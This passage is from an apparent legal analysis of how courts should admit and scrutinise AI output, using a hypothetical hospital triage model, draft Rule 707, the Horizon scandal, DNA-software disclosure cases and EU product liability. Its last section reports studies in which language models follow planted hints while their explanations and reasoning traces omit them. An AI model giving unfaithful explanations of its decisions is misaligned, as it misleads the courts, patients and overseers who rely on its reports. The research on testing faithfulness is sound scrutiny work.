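Many critics of the rule feared that it would let in more AI evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants, wanted a presumption that AI output needs an expert. Waters Kraus Paul & Siegel, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, argued that the rule would encourage parties to come to court without one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the rule's goals but thought its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee, called this fear a common misconception, because AI output is already easier to admit than a comparable expert opinion. Capra is right about the present law, but the rule also sets out how lawyers can get AI evidence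 admitted without an expert, and so permits them to try.

Other commenters thought "machine-generated" would cover emails and routine data logs. Capra replied that the rule applied only to output that would be expert opinion if a person gave it. Several plaintiffs' lawyers objected to the cost, and one argued that it would violate the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases. The hospital would bear that cost if it offered the recommendation, and so would the family if it wanted to use its own AI survival estimate, though the family would probably find it much harder to afford.

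Opinions also differed on whether the problem exists yet. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see how parties use AI evidence, and the Justice Department said the problem had not appeared in court. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is close to whom. Owens thought a plain copy might not need an expert, but the tool's inferences should have to meet Rule 702's standards.

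Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor who works on law and computing, strongly supported the rule. They said parties often call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, reasoning that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three ways to answer the demand for an expert. The strictest would have required an expert to testify to the jury at trial. The second would have required one only before trial, to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert at that earlier stage but allows exceptions.

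Clause (a) of this redraft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness. It states Rule 702's requirements in full, so judges no longer have to adapt language about human witnesses, and it places the burden on the party offering the output.

Under clause (b), meeting the requirements ordinarily takes an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. The committee's explanatory note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Roth read the clause to mean that the expert need not always testify and could submit a written statement. The hospital could therefore satisfy the judge with an engineer's affidavit and then show the jury the recommendation with no expert in the courtroom.

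Under clause (c), the hospital would have to give reasonable notice so that the family had a fair opportunity to respond. Roth suggested an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary.

Clause (d) replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps.

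Clause (e) uses a federal statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The triage model clearly qualifies. A risk score that a nurse could work out with a calculator probably would too, although concerns about opaque models hardly apply to it.

The note also tells judges what to look at:

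- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and can get access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

Even after a court admits the output, jurors cannot watch a lawyer cross-examine the system as they could an expert. The committee concedes in its note that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern". It suggests that the opponent could bring contrary data or its own expert. The opponent could also show that the system had produced inconsistent outputs, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent speaker whose words reach the jury. The judge could warn jurors too. An earlier draft of that warning told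 them not to assume that machine output was reliable or unreliable. The May version drops "or unreliable", so it warns them only against assuming that the output is reliable.

### Where the project stands

The committee agreed in May 2026 that it had changed the rule enough to need a second round of public comment, but it decided not to start one because members first wanted to hear from technologists and trial lawyers and to consider the rule together with a separate draft on deepfakes. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the judiciary's policymaking body, announced a committee meeting in Boston on October 15. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October symposium's purpose as deciding whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

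The outlook for adoption is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the deepfake rule could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 would take effect in December 2029. A federal judge hearing the triage case today would have only Rule 702, the authentication rules and their own discretion.

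The redraft is still the most detailed official attempt to set requirements for admitting AI output, and a judge could use its reasoning without waiting for the rule to be adopted.

### Systems nobody can explain

The most relevant part of the note for the triage model covers systems whose results nobody can explain. According to the note, this can happen because a machine "has developed the ability to program itself". That describes the triage model only loosely. The model is opaque because it is complex, and it doesn't change its own weights when a nurse enters a record.

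The note says that if nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find that the party offering the output has not proved the method reliable. It compares this to the testimony of an expert who relies on experience. A veteran fire investigator, for example, has to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is enough to support it. The comparison is imperfect because the investigator can answer a follow-up question about the particular fire, while an engineer from the vendor can describe how the model learned but not why it rejected a particular patient.

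Under the note, the party can overcome this problem by showing through an expert how the developers trained the system and establishing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. An earlier draft lacked the words "through an expert". With them, the hospital would need both a witness who knows the training process and good test results.

The note's requirement is hard to reconcile with clause (b), which lets a judge dispense with an expert in exceptional circumstances and doesn't exclude opaque models. A hospital with an impressive study but no expert would cite the clause, and the family would object by citing the note. LCJ had already objected to the first draft on the ground that limiting language in a note cannot control the text of a rule. The committee could resolve the conflict by moving the requirement into the rule.

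### Whether testing can replace explanation

Legal scholars disagree about whether this way out should exist. *Machines Like Me* (2024), an article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its collected papers, argues that it should not. *Daubert* tells judges to examine the method as well as the result. If nobody can trace how a neural network got from its input to its answer, a judge who admits the answer is accepting a result without its scientific foundation.

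Jurs and DeVito describe an image system that was trained to recognize horses and did so successfully, but turned out to be relying on a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse pictures. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would still have shown it to be accurate. A triage model could similarly rely on a phrase that doctors at one hospital tended to write in the records of patients they had given up on. It would score well at that hospital by repeating the doctors' pessimism, which the hospital would then be offering to the jury as independent evidence.

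In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that courts should admit evidence from a technique once independent testing shows that its results are accurate and consistent, even if its workings remain opaque. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of its safety, or one that has completed 100 safe flights and comes with no explanation. But Feigenson and Carney also reported that nobody yet appeared to have run tests on generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*, let alone published them in peer-reviewed form.

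A plausible explanation can be false, so Jurs and DeVito require the explanation to represent what the system actually did. For a language model, this may be harder to establish than an error rate.

A validation study can show how often the model is wrong about patients in general, which a judge needs to know to assess the method. An explanation might show whether the model was wrong about this patient. It seems reasonable to admit a well-tested opaque model on the validation study alone, as long as the jury learns that the explanation is missing. The quality of the tests then matters a great deal, and the horse pictures suggest that counting correct answers is not enough.

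### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the vendor tests the triage model on 300 past pneumonia patients who all went to intensive care, so the records show who survived. The model makes an error if it recommends intensive care for a patient who died or recommends against it for one who lived. It makes no errors. No real model is likely to do nearly this well, so the example favors the hospital.

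A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the chance is exactly 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless the sample is very small. For 300 cases, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

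The hospital's lawyer could tell the jury that the model is wrong at most about once in a hundred cases. The family's lawyer should ask how many of the 300 patients resembled the one who died. If only 60 were over 80 and had poor lung function, the test supports only a bound of about five in a hundred for such patients. The hospital is also relying on a recommendation against intensive care, and if the model made that recommendation for 20 of the 60, only those 20 cases test it for patients like this one.

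| Test cases, all without error | Number | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 300 | about 1% |
| Patients over 80 with poor lung function | 60 | about 5% |
| Those among the 60 whom the model would have refused | 20 | about 14% |

The model may be just as accurate for older patients as for everyone else, but the study is too small to show it. The vendor would need about 300 patients like this one to bring the bound for them down to 1%. The aircraft example has the same weakness, since 100 safe flights rule out only a crash rate above about 3%.

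The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the bound, the system would complete the test without errors less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the error rate is below the bound.

Doctors chose which past patients to send to intensive care, and they may have sent the stronger 81-year-olds and kept the frail ones on the ward. The 60 patients would then be healthier than the one who died, and a larger sample selected in the same way would not correct that difference.

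The vendor may also have tested the model differently from the way the hospital uses it. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 90% of runs on a typical case. A vendor that runs each case five times and counts the majority answer will record an error in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor who runs it once will get a wrong answer 10% of the time. An expert can find this difference in minutes by reading the test protocol, but a jury told only that the model is "99% accurate" could not guess it.

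Neither Rule 702 nor the redraft sets a maximum error rate, so a judge might well admit the recommendation with an error bound of 5% and leave the rest to the jury. But the redraft calls for validation in similar circumstances, which would give the family grounds to insist on the bound for 60 patients, or for 20, instead of the bound for 300.

### England's presumption that computers work

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The party relying on the output does not have to prove anything about the machine until its opponent has raised a real doubt.

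English law was once stricter in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer had been operating properly. In practice, this requirement was fairly easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the store's tills were working, because she was familiar with them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999, leaving in place the ordinary presumption that a computer was working properly.

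Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls at many Post Office branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran them. Prosecutors secured more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

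The presumption made these convictions easier to obtain. To challenge the figures, a branch manager needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems also contributed. Misra's lawyers disputed the software and cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution. A lawyer advising the Post Office later concluded that the engineer had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. An expert from the vendor may therefore not solve the problem, because cross-examination of that expert can fail if the other side has no records to check the answers against.

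In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. The ministry wanted a way to test such evidence without forcing prosecutors to prove the reliability of every text message and breath test. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law.

The presumption fits AI even less well than it fitted Horizon. Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions, which an engineer with the right records could find. The triage model can be wrong about an 81-year-old even when the hardware is sound and the model works as its developers intended, so a family that had to show a malfunction first might never find one.

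Ontario's draft rules on AI evidence in civil cases take the opposite approach and would require the party relying on an AI output to show that the output is valid and reliable. The province's existing law on electronic records deals mainly with whether a record is intact, so the hospital could establish that its log is genuine without showing that the recommendation was sound. Under the draft rules, the hospital would have to produce its validation study even if the family had found nothing wrong with the model.

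## Getting the model and its records into the case

To find out why the triage model turned away one particular patient, the family's expert needs the model itself and the records of what it did that day, because a validation study can't explain an individual decision. A human witness brings their knowledge into the courtroom, but people can question an AI system only if they can run it or read its records. The hospital and the vendor hold nearly all of the model and records.

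### What the family has to ask for

| What the family needs | Why it matters | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | Another version may answer differently | Vendor |
| Settings, such as the temperature | They affect how much the answer varies between runs | Vendor or hospital |
| The standing instructions | They are part of the input and may mention age or bed shortages | Vendor or hospital |
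| The patient's record as the model received it | Staff may have left something out | Hospital |
| Logs | They show what the model wrote and when the doctor opened it | Hospital and vendor |
| Training and test records | They show whether the vendor knew of errors with older patients | Vendor |
| Computing power | A large model won't run on an ordinary laptop | Vendor |
| Expert help | Somebody has to know what to request and how to read it | The family has to pay for it |

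An expert who has the model's version, settings, instructions and the patient record can attempt a replay by running the same model again on the recorded inputs. The answers can vary from run to run, so the expert also needs the log of the original run.

Logs can supply much of the evidence in a case. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes a Sofia court that used a bank's log files, text messages and the timing of each step to judge how careless a customer had been in a phishing fraud. In an election dispute, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court did not accept data fragments that lacked context, such as voting machine memory without the matching protocols. The family should therefore ask for the complete log of the admission, because a single screenshot would be easy to dispute.

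### The circular demand

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines what happens to such requests. The researchers started with cases they knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations in both directions and used AI research tools to look for court orders that never appeared in published opinions. They found 13 cases or groups of cases, ranging from disputes over DNA software to copyright suits. Because they searched for disputes over access, the collection shows how companies resist disclosure but not how often they succeed.

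The company behind a system usually has the advantage in seven areas: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs from actual use, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure (the tools for running and analyzing the model). Public debate has concentrated on models and, increasingly, data, but Cen and colleagues think expertise, computing power and infrastructure deserve as much attention. For example, a family that won access to the triage model's weights might have no machine to run them on.

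Companies object to requests by arguing that the other side has not shown why it needs the material, and that secrecy, privacy or cost rules out disclosure in any case. Together, these objections create what Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. The vendor doesn't have to let the family examine the model until they say what is wrong with it, which they can't do without examining it. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof".

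Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In his employment case, he asked for the data used to test the software for bias. Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed, although its fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The court accepted the reply. If courts routinely accept such replies, a vendor that never tests its triage model on patients over 80 will have no damaging test results to hand over.

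Still, judges have good reason to ask for some justification for a disclosure request, since a party could otherwise use requests to run up its opponent's costs or search for a claim it doesn't yet have. But it is hard to decide how much justification to ask for from someone who has seen only the output.

### A test for deciding what to disclose

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access to a model can often replace another. If the vendor won't reveal the model's weights, the family may learn as much by running the model many times and reading the logs. They build this idea into a three-part test for judges.

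In the first step, the judge compares what each side has in the seven areas. The request fails if the family can already prove its claim, or if it couldn't prove the claim even with everything the vendor has, for example because the doctor never opened the recommendation. The request in the triage case would probably pass this step, since the family has little more than a printout and a death certificate.

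The second step compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the family reproduce the basis of its claim. The request passes if

benefit of the request / risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline / risk of the baseline,

where the benefit goes to the family and the vendor bears the risk. In the triage case, the baseline might be permission to run the same version repeatedly on the patient's record, with the original instructions and settings. Suppose this is worth $100,000 to the family and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of $10,000, a ratio of 10. If adding the test results for patients over 80 raises the benefit to $180,000 and the risk to $15,000, the ratio is 12 and the larger request passes.

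In the third step, the vendor can propose a substitute, such as tests by a neutral expert. The substitute must serve the family's purpose equally well and must not lower the ratio. If the vendor has deleted the old version, an offer to run the patient's record through the new one should fail, because the new version's answer would prove little about the old one. Logs of the old version's recommendations for similar patients might be enough. The vendor could even keep everything secret and let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

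The arithmetic in the second step is the weakest part. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requesting side would have to spend to recreate the access for itself, yet they expect requests for model weights, which are very expensive to recreate, usually to fail. Suppose the triage model cost $20 million to build and a leak would wipe out that value. With a 5% chance of a leak, the risk is $1 million, the ratio of benefit to risk is 20, and the request passes. With a 20% chance, the risk is $4 million, the ratio is 5, and the request fails. The result depends on an estimate that the vendor is best placed to make and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. A judge could leave out the ratios and still ask the more useful question of what the family is trying to prove and which combination of access would let it do so.

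### *Chubbs* and the missing explanation

Courts have argued longest about access to TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. It analyzes samples containing several people's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Defendants have asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote.

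In the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. One laboratory matched him to a DNA profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. TrueAllele reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs wanted TrueAllele's code to find out which assumptions that number depended on. The trial judge ordered disclosure and offered a protective order. When the prosecution still refused, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

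The Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It held that a defendant must first show specifically why a trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert had said that only the code would allow a full check, but had not explained how he would use it. Defense counsel already had manuals, patents and articles, and the court counted her understanding of the method against her claim that she needed the code. The court also held that the confrontation right did not entitle Chubbs to privileged material before trial.

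But manuals and articles describe what a program is supposed to do. They can't show whether the programmers carried it out correctly.

### What the FST audit found

New York City's medical examiner had developed a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who reviewed it, found that the program did not use the method its validation studies had tested. It left some DNA locations out of the calculation without notifying the user. One published excerpt of the code removed data when the frequencies of the genetic variants added up to more than 0.97.

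Omitting a location matters because these programs multiply the results from the separate locations. If one location points away from the suspect with a ratio of 0.1 and the others give a combined ratio of 1,000, the total should be 100, but the program reports 1,000 when it leaves that location out. Two computer scientists later told a New Jersey court that the hidden function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. FST's publications and validation materials did not mention the function, and the programmers may have added it after a validation study. The medical examiner's office stopped using FST.

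### *Pickett* and the 21 refusals

The FST audit was central to *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Police had arrested Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver. The judges ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code and records of its testing, design, bugs and changes, under a protective order.

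Like the California court, the Appellate Division required a specific showing of need. It told trial judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, including expert support, how precisely the defendant had described the material, how the court could protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. The main difference was the defense's evidence of need. Adams, now Pickett's expert, explained in a 24-page declaration what he would examine and why, and he could point to what the FST code had revealed.

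The judges also doubted the evidence that had satisfied other courts. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and testified for the prosecution, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation papers. Many earlier rulings relied on one another and on Perlin's work, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

Their reasoning was weaker on STRmix, a competing DNA program. They wrote that analysts had found coding errors after a court forced its developer to reveal the code, but conceded later in the opinion that testing had found errors first. STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. In a later case, the State of New Jersey accused a defense expert of misleading the court about what source code review had found. The argument for reading the code therefore rests mainly on FST.

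Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The parties also kept arguing over the format and terms of access. In a later presentation, Cybergenetics (2022) called demands for source code a "gambit" to suppress incriminating evidence and argued that scientific reliability comes from testing.

*Pickett* remains an exception. Cen and colleagues found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 TrueAllele proceedings where the parties disputed access to the code. The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. Courts applying versions of *Frye* refused in 16 of 17 cases, and state courts applying *Daubert* refused in all three, although testing and error rates are factors under *Daubert*. The three courts that ordered disclosure all ruled fairly late in the series, after reviews of comparable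 software had found errors. Many of the refusals relied on the same early Pennsylvania decision, so the 21 are not independent judgments. STRmix's developer has also won. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* summarizes a 2018 decision that refused a defendant the program, its code and the developer's internal validation studies.

The triage family would learn less from source code than FST's critics did, because a language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights. But ordinary software prepares the patient's record for the model, and that software could have a fault like FST's. If it cut off long records after a certain number of pages, the model might never have received a specialist's note recommending intensive care.

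### Trade secrets and protective orders

In California and New Jersey, the owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge who orders disclosure can protect the secret by limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it.

The terms of such an order can make access nearly useless. In *Pickett*, the company and the prosecution offered a supervised inspection with only handwritten notes allowed. They also wanted an automatic $1 million penalty if anyone mishandled the material, and $3 million in insurance. Perlin himself estimated that reading the 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years. The Appellate Division took this as proof that reading the code was not enough and that Adams needed to run it. The judges pointed to a model order from a federal court in California that handles major patent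 cases. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty.

A workable order for the triage case would let the family's expert run the model, save its answers and discuss them with an intensive care specialist. It could bar anyone who works for a competitor and require the hospital to remove names from other patients' records.

Judges can also order disclosure of some materials but not others. In the *Lokken* litigation over UnitedHealth's care prediction tool, the court ordered the insurer to produce documents about how the tool works but not its source code. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of a risk score at sentencing without ordering disclosure of the program's secret method for calculating it.

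### Vendors outside the lawsuit

Because the family sued the vendor, they can use the ordinary discovery rules against it. But if the vendor built the triage model on a language model rented from an AI company, the family would need to subpoena that company, which is not a party to the suit. Under the federal rules, a judge can cancel a subpoena that asks an outsider for trade secrets unless the party seeking them shows a substantial need it can't meet another way. If the company is in another state, a second court may have to get involved. Chubbs needed an order from a Pennsylvania court to bring Perlin and the code to California.

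Even the customer may not be able to get the material. When teachers in Houston challenged the software that scored their work, the school district said it could not produce the code because the vendor had never shared it. In Mobley's case, the records that would show how applicants fared are on Workday's servers. Workday says the records belong to the employers, and the employers have referred Mobley's lawyers back to Workday.

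A hospital buying a model could avoid much of this by insisting on a contract that gives it copies of the logs and requires the vendor to keep old versions.

### When the evidence disappears

A vendor that has updated its model may have no business reason to keep the old version, so the family's lawyer should write to the hospital and the vendor as soon as possible and ask them to keep the model version, instructions, settings and logs. A general request to preserve "all documents" might not stop a scheduled update.

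Even an early request to preserve records can fail. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspapers learned almost a year after filing that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs, despite a letter asking it to. OpenAI cited its users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to keep the logs, and that December the court ordered it to produce 20 million of them in anonymized form. The results of the newspapers' searches of OpenAI's training data were also erased, after more than 150 hours of work on a computer that OpenAI provided. Each side blamed the other. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that made it usable.

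Some organizations routinely delete records. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, applicants for a study permit wanted the spreadsheets that immigration officers had used to review their case, but the department deleted such spreadsheets daily. The judge remarked that this "may not reflect best practice" but ordered no change.

US federal courts can penalize a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records it should have kept. But a judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A vendor that retired the triage model on its normal schedule would say it had no such intention, and the family would find that hard to disprove.

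### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has tried to end the circular demand through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

Suppose the patient had died in a German hospital. Under Article 9 of the directive, a family that presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. This standard is easier to meet than the one in *Chubbs* because the family would not have to explain in advance how each item would help its case.

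Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the vendor doesn't disclose the required evidence. The court must presume the same if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

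A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect, a causal link or both. If the family can show that what it can't prove is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that claimants need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show this difficulty. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

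The family may still fail to prove causation. They would have to show that intensive care would probably have saved a frail 81-year-old, or at least that the death was typical of the defect, and access to the model doesn't settle that medical question. The vendor also has to disclose only evidence it still has, so the duty may not help if the vendor has deleted the old version. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim that the hospital used the model carelessly would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed separate disclosure rules for such claims in an AI Liability Directive but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

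EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A triage model installed in 2025 would remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule, unless a later update changed the model so substantially that it counted as a new product.

A family can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the state of national law matters. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new product liability act in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that were not enough, the family might have to sue the government for failing to implement the directive on time.

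## Asking the model to explain its decision

Once the family's lawyer can run the triage model, the obvious question to ask it is why it recommended against intensive care. The model will almost certainly give a fluent answer that reads like a doctor's review of a case. This answer is a self-report, meaning what a model says when asked why it produced an output. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely the stated explanation matches what actually produced the output. An explanation can make good medical sense and be unfaithful, because something else may have produced the recommendation.

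### A judge questions Copilot

Judge Jonathan Schopf tried something close to this in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about whether a trustee should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert had used Copilot but could not recall his prompt, so Schopf wrote his own. He asked what $250,000 put into a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on a second, and a little more than $951,000 on a third. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but a calculation like this has one right answer, and Schopf thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

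He then asked Copilot "are you accurate", and it replied that it aimed to be, but was only as good as its sources. Its answer to "are you reliable" began "You bet". When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, it said that experts should always verify them first. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* quotes the news site Ars Technica's verdict that Copilot trusted its outputs less than the expert did.

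Copilot would very likely have recommended expert review whether its figure was right or wrong, so its replies aren't evidence about the calculation. Schopf inferred only that Copilot's developers know a trained person has to supervise it. He treated the replies as evidence of how a company built its product, which they may well be. The three different figures were better evidence, and he could get them without asking Copilot anything about itself.

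Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should first go through a hearing under *Frye*, the general acceptance test. The expert had insisted that such use of AI was generally accepted in his field, but he could not name a publication that said so. The ruling comes from a trial-level court, and the case did not depend on it, because Schopf had already rejected the expert's figures for other reasons, including a starting date more than three years too early.

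Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, sees no need for a special AI rule, because experts must already show their work. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet would probably have to hand over the spreadsheet. Goldman's view seems right for *Weber*, where the missing prompt was much of the problem. But in the triage case, even if the hospital has the whole prompt on file, the family still won't know why the model answered as it did.

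### Why a later answer may not report the decision

A language model works only from its weights and the text in the current session. If the lawyer opens a new session and asks why the model refused intensive care to an 81-year-old with pneumonia, the model has no patient record or earlier output to consult. It may say so, or give general reasons for refusing such patients.

The lawyer can paste in the record and the original recommendation. The model then has about as much information as a doctor from another hospital who reads the file, and its answer is a guess about why somebody might have written that recommendation. Part of the original context may still be missing, because some providers hide the reasoning trace. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven leading models. They had to attach an encrypted record of the model's reasoning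 to every replay for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and they could not include the hidden reasoning at all for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lawyer with only a printout of the conversation would not have the hidden reasoning for either model.

The vendor may also have updated the model since the decision, so that the version answering is not the one that made it. The new version might have recommended intensive care for this patient, but if the lawyer asks why the model refused, the new version may still give reasons for refusing.

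Even the right version of the model, given the full record, generates a new explanation each time it is asked. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each, and had them list the key factors behind each answer. Google's medical model MedGemma gave the same answer in 96% of runs, but its lists of factors from two runs overlapped by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two lists of five factors that share one factor would score 1/9, or 0.11. Some of the mismatch may come from wording, since one list might use "low oxygen" and another "hypoxia". The full explanations were much more alike. Still, a lawyer who asks once could get a list of reasons that the next run would not repeat.

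### Whether the stated reasons made a difference

The explanation on the doctor's screen, which cited age and lung function, avoids these problems because the model produced it along with the recommendation, but it can still be unfaithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a practical way to test for this by adding one fact to the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the fact. In its example, a model judges a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" reverses the verdict, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

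Researchers have also deleted what an explanation cites to see whether the answer changes. Bolla and colleagues removed the cited medical concepts from each question one at a time, and only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one case GPT-4o mini had cited a newborn's heart defect and unusual facial features. Its answer changed when the researchers deleted the heart defect but not when they deleted the facial features. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Blacking out the material behind a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

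The 23.3% is a rough estimate of how often a cited fact was necessary, and it doesn't mean that the other cited facts played no part. If a patient is 81 and has failing lungs and kidney disease, deleting any one of these facts may leave the recommendation unchanged even though the model used all three. This may also explain why cited concepts in the study by Bolla and colleagues mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), since easy cases probably contain more evidence than the answer needs. The estimate could also be too high, because the models sometimes changed their answers between identical runs, so some of the changes after a deletion may have been due to chance.

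Planted hints give clearer results because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct one, and the three models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases. The explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in about half the cases. A line about bed shortages in the hospital's standing instructions could influence the triage model in the same way, and the doctor couldn't tell from the model's explanation.

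### What reasoning traces leave out

A model's reasoning trace might reveal more than its final explanation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints toward a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

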